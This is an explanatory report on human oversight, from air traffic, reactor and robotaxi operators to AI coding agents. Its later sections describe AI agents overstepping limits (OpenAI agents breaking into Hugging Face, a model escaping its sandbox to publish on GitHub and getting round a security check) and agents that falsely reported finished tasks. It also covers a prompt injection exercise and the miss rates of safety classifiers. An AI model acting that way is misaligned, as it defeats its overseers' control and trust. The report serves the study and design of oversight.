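How long someone can work without a break depends on the task. European Union rules normally limit airport staff to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. British air traffic controllers have long had to take a half-hour break after at most two hours. American reactor operators may work up to 16 hours in any 24 and up to 72 hours in any seven days. A screener searches a steady stream of images for something that rarely appears, while a reactor operator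 has varied tasks and colleagues to talk to.

A remote worker who answers a question every minute or two works more like a controller, while one who watches several quiet camera feeds works more like a screener and needs shorter spells. Rotating people between the two kinds of work would give each of them a change without leaving a post empty. Rotating in the middle of a case works badly because the new person has to work out what has already been tried.

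The proposal to let pilots sleep during the cruise led researchers to study handovers closely. Before one pilot leaves, the two review the aircraft's condition, the route ahead, emergency procedures and where the flight should be when the pilot returns. After the experiments, Rutten and colleagues recommended that they also discuss alternative airports and the weather there. A returning pilot should read the instruments and logs without disturbing the pilot who is flying, and then get the briefing.

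In an emergency, the pilot at the controls should complete the urgent actions before briefing anyone. In the experiments, crews who had to end a rest period early reported difficulty working as a team again. A robotaxi team faces the same problem when extra staff arrive during a surge. An experienced worker who spends five minutes briefing ten newcomers answers ten fewer questions, so the company should put a short written summary on the newcomers' screens, listing the streets affected and any instructions already sent to the cars.

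### How many alarms can an operator handle?

An alarm is useful only if the operator has time to act on it. Under EEMUA 191, a widely used industrial guide, an average of one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable for one operator in normal conditions. Engineers often define an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. Before an explosion at an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in about 11 minutes. That is roughly one every two or three seconds, too fast for anyone to understand each alarm, let alone decide which ones mattered.

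These limits do not apply directly to robotaxis. A remote worker who spends 30 seconds on each question and is busy 70 percent of the time answers 84 questions an hour, 14 times the acceptable rate for alarms. The worker can do this because each question is self-contained and specifies what information the car needs. A plant alarm signals a symptom, such as falling pressure, and the operator has to find the cause.

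Designers can reduce alarm floods by grouping alarms that have the same cause and removing those that require no action. NuScale's control room ranks its alarms and links them to the written response procedures. But grouping can hide an urgent request. If a robotaxi company combines 200 requests from a blackout into one alarm, it must still separately show any car blocking an ambulance.

### Training, drills and manual practice

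The advisory committee that reviewed NuScale's plan warned that operators might become over-confident in the computer interface. It recommended drills in which the interface fails completely, and others in which it fails partly and more confusingly. Partial failures are probably harder to handle, because an operator may have no reason to doubt a screen that still shows a temperature from ten minutes ago.

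A robotaxi company could run a similar drill by replaying a blackout to its workers, with requests arriving at five times the usual rate and some camera feeds frozen. NuScale kept its test scenarios from the participants because a drill measures memory if people know what is coming.

Operators also need practice at the work that automation normally does, or their skills fade. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep their licence active, and they take regular simulator tests. Since 2013, the FAA has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. The equivalent skill for a remote assistant is interpreting a street without the software's help. A company could maintain it by sometimes hiding the car's suggestion during training, so the worker has to judge from the video alone.

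### Does expertise improve supervision?

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. They classed 11 as novices, 11 as intermediate and 5 as experienced. For each tunnel, everyone watched the same recording of the robot until they decided to step in. They could do this once, by marking a place on the map for the robot to go. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much more of the tunnel the robot explored.

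Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate or experienced participants. Experienced participants gave the robot more time to free itself and were better at pointing it away from the obstacle. The robot covered significantly more ground after intermediate or experienced participants intervened than it did alone. Novices' interventions made no significant difference on average, and some made the result worse.

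Confidence was a poor guide to ability. On a scale of 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 on average, experienced participants at 6.8 and intermediate ones at 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 participants gave a rating. A company that promotes its most confident workers could therefore promote the wrong ones.

The study is small, and its statistics appear to treat the 108 interventions as if each came from a different person, which exaggerates how certain the differences are. Waiting also carries little risk when a robot is stuck in a tunnel. It is much riskier for a remote worker to wait and see whether a car on a railway crossing will recover on its own. The results therefore support teaching people when to wait, but do not show that waiting is generally better.

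Most participants, especially the novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. This suggests having new workers answer the questions that cars send, and experienced ones look for problems that the cars have not reported. In one tunnel, the robot went back over a long stretch it had already explored instead of entering a shorter new one. It was not stuck, so a robot that calls for help only when stuck would not have called. Only a few participants noticed the mistake, and in that tunnel the robot did better alone than with human help.

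### Authority to stop, and what to record

Reactor operators in the United States have the authority to shut down a reactor if they think it is unsafe. NuScale's design makes this decision easier, because shutting down one reactor needlessly cuts the plant's output by only a twelfth. A robotaxi company can similarly limit the disruption by letting a worker stop cars in one district without suspending the whole service.

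Giving people formal authority to intervene is often not enough to make them use it. Many airlines promise not to punish pilots who abandon a landing and go around for another attempt, but the Flight Safety Foundation found that crews do so in only about 3 percent of the approaches that are unstable enough to require it. Most landings from unstable approaches end well, so pilots learn from experience that they can usually continue.

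Managers can discourage stops without forbidding them, for example by ranking workers on how quickly they clear requests. When errors are rare, even a good reviewer's stops are mostly needless, so a company that criticises workers for needless stops would criticise them for most of the stops they make. It should instead judge a stop by what the worker could see at the time, and accept the delay as part of running the service safely.

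People also report their own mistakes more readily if they do not expect punishment. In the United States, pilots can report incidents to a confidential system run by NASA, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. A remote worker who realises an hour later that a "No" should have been a "Yes" is the best, and possibly the only, source of information about that error.

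A company can use these reports and the ordinary logs to revise its boundaries. For each request, the log should record the question, what the worker saw, the answer, the time taken and what happened afterwards. Suppose a company wants to let its cars cross dark signals without confirmation once it is 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of their choices are wrong. It would need about 300 confirmations in a row without a correction if workers catch every wrong choice, or about 375 if they catch only 80 percent.

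Both figures assume that future crossings resemble those in the log. A company that collects 375 confirmations on quiet afternoons learns little about a blackout at rush hour. The company should also record requests that nobody answered in time. These tend to come from the busiest periods, so omitting them would make conditions look easier than they were.

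## How is human control divided for AI agents that act through software?

An AI agent that runs commands, edits files and sends messages can act thousands of times an hour, so it may need human input far more often than a robotaxi, which sends its remote workers only an occasional question. If an agent takes 2,000 actions an hour and requests approval for one in 20, its user gets 100 requests, which take 50 minutes to review at 30 seconds each. Someone with two such agents would have 100 minutes of reviewing for every hour the agents run. Hiring more reviewers rarely makes sense, because the reviewer is usually the person who gave the agent the work to save time.

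Approving actions one at a time also cannot prevent harm that arises only from many actions combined. A clerk checking each of Knight Capital's orders individually might have approved them all.

### How users respond to permission prompts

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs programs on the user's computer. It originally asked permission before changing a file or running most commands. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that "approval fatigue" appeared within weeks, as users who saw more prompts paid less attention to each. Users approved about 93 percent of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 percent.

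A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work, so they evidently read some of what it presents. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so these rejections are weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous command.

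Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve an AI agent's actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, a separate AI model that judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

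The testers had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. Those who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain part of the decline. And Anthropic published the result while announcing that the classifier would become the default for most subscribers. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half. Requiring both the testers and the classifier to approve each command would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943, because the testers stopped just 6 commands that the classifier allowed.

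Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Experienced users are more likely to let an agent act without prior approval, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 percent to about 9 percent. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

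It is harder to tell how well that veto works. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of cases), and in 17 percent of cases because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures do not show how often anyone interrupted in time to prevent harm. In the longest 0.1 percent of turns, Claude Code worked for more than 45 minutes, and few people can watch a screen attentively for that long.

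Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. It sought approval or confirmation in only 11 percent of its stops and offered a choice between approaches in 35 percent. Users can usually make such a choice better than the agent can, because it depends on what they want. The percentages are approximate because Anthropic used its own model to classify the stops and, for privacy reasons, could not read the underlying sessions.

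### Sandboxes and automatic reviewers

A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around a program. The sandbox described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) lets Claude Code change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. Both limits are necessary because without the network limit the agent could send out confidential files, and without the file limit it could alter the system to regain network access.

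The agent works without asking inside the sandbox and requests permission only to cross the boundary. This cut permission prompts by 84 percent in Anthropic's internal use. At that rate, the agent in the invented example would send 16 requests an hour instead of 100, and they would take 8 minutes in total. The 84 percent figure measures the drop in interruptions, not how much harm the sandbox prevented.

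An automatic reviewer can handle most of the remaining requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that decides whether Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may cross its sandbox boundary. Sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval, which in the invented example would mean one interruption every two hours. The reviewing agent approves around 99 percent of the requests it receives, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users, which is another reason not to judge a reviewer by its approval rate alone.

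An AI agent can replace the human reviewer without loosening the boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that the feature gives Codex no additional access to files or the network. If the reviewing agent refuses a request, Codex must find a safer way or ask the user. When a person decides, OpenAI lets its own staff approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. Approval for the session turns a run-time decision into a boundary that expires when the session ends.

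Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an early version of its classifier. A fast first check wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff. A slower second check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4 percent but also let through some dangerous actions. The share of missed cases rose from 6.6 to 17 percent in a set of 52 real cases where Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate after both checks could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

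In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite their history. Another person reading the instructions may make the same mistake, but the user who wrote them can explain what they meant.

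When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it returns to the user. The first limit fits the evidence that agents' errors come in clusters. The second is the same however long the session runs, so at 2,000 actions an hour and a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, an agent would reach it in two and a half hours without doing anything wrong.

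The classifier also did better in real use, though this comparison is weaker than the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. An AI model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so differences between users or their tasks may explain some of the gap.

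Independent measurements are scarce. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber uses Anthropic's figures to discuss approval habits. Two outside companies have tested the classifier, but Anthropic arranged both tests. Apollo Research wrote artificial attacks, and the classifier missed 12 percent of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterward.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the classifier switched on. But only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the test shows little about how much the classifier helps. Anthropic still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to production systems.

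### Checking that the boundary holds

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People cannot veto an action they don't know about, so the boundary around such a test has to contain the agents even when no one is monitoring them.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the incident as a reason to strengthen monitoring and containment. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* lists the changes, including stronger isolation, cutting models off from the internet and continuous security testing. Continuous testing matters because a boundary that worked when engineers built it can fail after someone connects a new tool or changes a setting.

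A boundary can also work as designed and still allow harm. Anthropic describes a flaw that an outside researcher reported in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The software correctly restricted the agent to a list of approved internet addresses, but one of them also let the agent send files to a stranger's account. Anthropic had thought of the list as a set of destinations, but it permitted everything the agent could do at each one, so the company added a check on whose account the agent was using.

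Limits on what the agent can reach are especially important when harmful instructions come from the user. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code malicious instructions. The agent sent out confidential login details in 24 of 25 repetitions. A reviewer who checks only whether the user wanted an action would have found nothing wrong, because the user had requested it. A sandbox that kept the login details out of the agent's reach would have prevented the loss regardless of who made the request.

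Tighter isolation can make supervision harder. Some of Anthropic's business customers found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the sealed environment where Claude Cowork ran. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which they can use to improve the limits but not to stop an action in progress.

### Monitoring sequences of actions

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, and most reviewers judge one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why neither was enough for a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

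In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack workspace. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to publish on GitHub, and the model followed those, getting out of its sandbox to do so. In another test, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and worked around a security check. OpenAI says each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the result.

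OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. The user ordinarily has a veto, but after a pause the work can continue only if the user approves it.

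Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process that the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using, which failed only because it timed out. The low rating may still be fair, since the damage would have been limited to that machine.

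OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. It said the first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, but it did not publish the monitor's catch rate or how often the monitor paused sessions needlessly. The tests were based on failures OpenAI already knew about, so they are weak evidence of how the monitor would handle new kinds of failure.

### Anticipatory oversight

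Anyone who monitors a sequence of actions needs a standard to judge it by. Baum and colleagues argue that the user should supply that standard before the agent starts. Their example is a secretary agent that manages a research group leader's correspondence. It processes dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting replies, arranging meetings and declining unimportant requests.

Over a week, the agent declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to them. The group leader considers supervising students one of her main duties and would reject this pattern if she saw it. Asking her to approve each refusal would not have prevented this, because she would have found nothing wrong with any of them.

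Baum and colleagues want an academic who delegates work to a software agent to write a "normative agenda" for it. The agenda states the agent's purposes and which of them come first when they conflict. It also sets authorisation boundaries, such as a ban on forwarding unpublished manuscripts, and lists considerations, such as her duty to students, for cases that no rule settles. Finally, it specifies escalation triggers, the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back to her. She can still intervene at run time, but mainly in cases she has chosen beforehand.

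After the agent has worked for a while, she inspects the record, revises the agenda and repeats the cycle. She may never have written down that students come first, because she did not realise it needed saying. If the agent declined 60 percent of students' requests and 20 percent of everyone else's, a weekly count by type of sender would make the problem obvious. She should also check the calendar itself rather than rely on the agent's summary, since agents in a study cited by Baum and colleagues reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

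Their four kinds of failure help to establish who should answer for a bad result:

- If she left students out of the agenda, the failure is one of specification, and she has to answer for it.
- If she mentioned them but the software could not turn her words into something the agent could act on, the failure is one of translation, and the provider answers.
- If the software gave the agent a usable instruction that it did not follow, the failure is one of compliance, and the provider again answers.
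- If nobody compared the record with the agenda, the failure is one of inspection. She answers if she neglected to look, and the provider does if its records were unreadable.

An organisation could write an agenda, hold reviews and file reports without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues accept that their method can create this illusion of control, but argue that its requirements make the pretence easier to identify. The agenda must give reasons rather than just list rules, the inspection must cover patterns across many actions, and the user remains answerable even if she completed every required step.

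That reply helps only if someone competent looks closely. A more direct check, based on the tracking condition for meaningful human control, would be for the group leader to change one entry in the agenda and replay last month's requests in a sandbox. If she moves students to the top of the list and the agent still declines the same meetings, the agenda does not influence that decision.

Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account and report no trial of it. They concede that this kind of oversight takes a lot of the user's time and will fail in practice if the user gets no support. They still think organisations should postpone using high-risk agents until developers can build ones that people can oversee in this way.

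### Who should get the question?

An escalation trigger is useless if it sends the agent's question to someone who cannot answer it. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes handling all such questions in one separate system that an organisation's agents share. The organisation decides in advance when an agent must ask, whom it asks, what that person has to do, and through which channel the question arrives.

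Suppose a purchasing agent with a $10,000 limit has a $40,000 invoice to pay. It sends the shared system the proposed payment, the state of the task and its confidence. The system finds the manager responsible for that budget and requests approval or rejection by text message, because the payment is due today. The agent continues once it has the answer. For a smaller irregularity, the system might only email someone a note to read later.

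The two proposals can be combined, since a normative agenda can specify when an agent should ask a human and the shared system can deliver the question. Sharing one system also lets an organisation change an approval limit for every agent at once and keep all the answers in one log. But a fault in that system could leave every agent waiting, so each agent still needs a fallback.

Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may show that agents can safely take those actions alone. This is risky when the people approving are not paying attention. To reach the 95 percent confidence used earlier for dark signals, an organisation would need about 300 approvals in a row from perfect reviewers, but about 2,200 from reviewers who catch 13.6 percent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did. An organisation should therefore use test errors to measure how many errors its reviewers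 catch before it treats their approvals as evidence. Cheng and Cheng describe a design but give no results from using it.

### Limits, sampling or approval?

The best guides to how people should control an action are its reversibility and its reach. An action is reversible if someone can easily undo it before it does harm. Its reach is how far its effects extend beyond the user's workspace.

| Action | Example | Suitable control |
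|---|---|---|
| Reversible, stays in the workspace | Editing a file with saved earlier versions | Free action inside a sandbox, with checks on a sample |
| Reversible, affects others | Declining a meeting | Preset limits, with regular checks for patterns |
| Irreversible, stays in the workspace | Deleting the only copy of a file | An automatic backup first, or else approval |
| Irreversible, affects others | Publishing a report or deleting customer records | Approval by a person, or a ban if the task never needs it |

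People have time to approve an agent's actions if they review only the irreversible ones. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 2,000 actions an hour would need 16 approvals an hour, which would take a person 32 minutes at two minutes each. The estimate is an average across many kinds of agent, and an agent that mostly sends e-mails to customers would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

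Reviewing a random sample of an agent's actions suits actions that people can correct later. If 1 percent of the actions are wrong, a person who checks 50 at random has about a 40 percent chance of finding an error. This is acceptable for edits to a draft but a poor way to protect customer records.

Deleting the result of an action does not always reverse it. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission that its model had made, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Publishing therefore counts as irreversible. Designers can make some actions reversible by delaying them. An e-mail system that holds each message for ten minutes gives the user time to veto it, and a secretary agent could hold its refusals until the group leader has seen the day's list.

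Approval also depends on the approver understanding the request. Anthropic decided that typical Claude Cowork users, who are not programmers, could not be expected to judge technical commands, so it relied on a fixed boundary instead. For an irreversible action, the request should state the consequence in plain words, such as how many customer records the agent will delete and whether a backup exists. If nobody available can judge that consequence, the agent should not have the access needed for the action.
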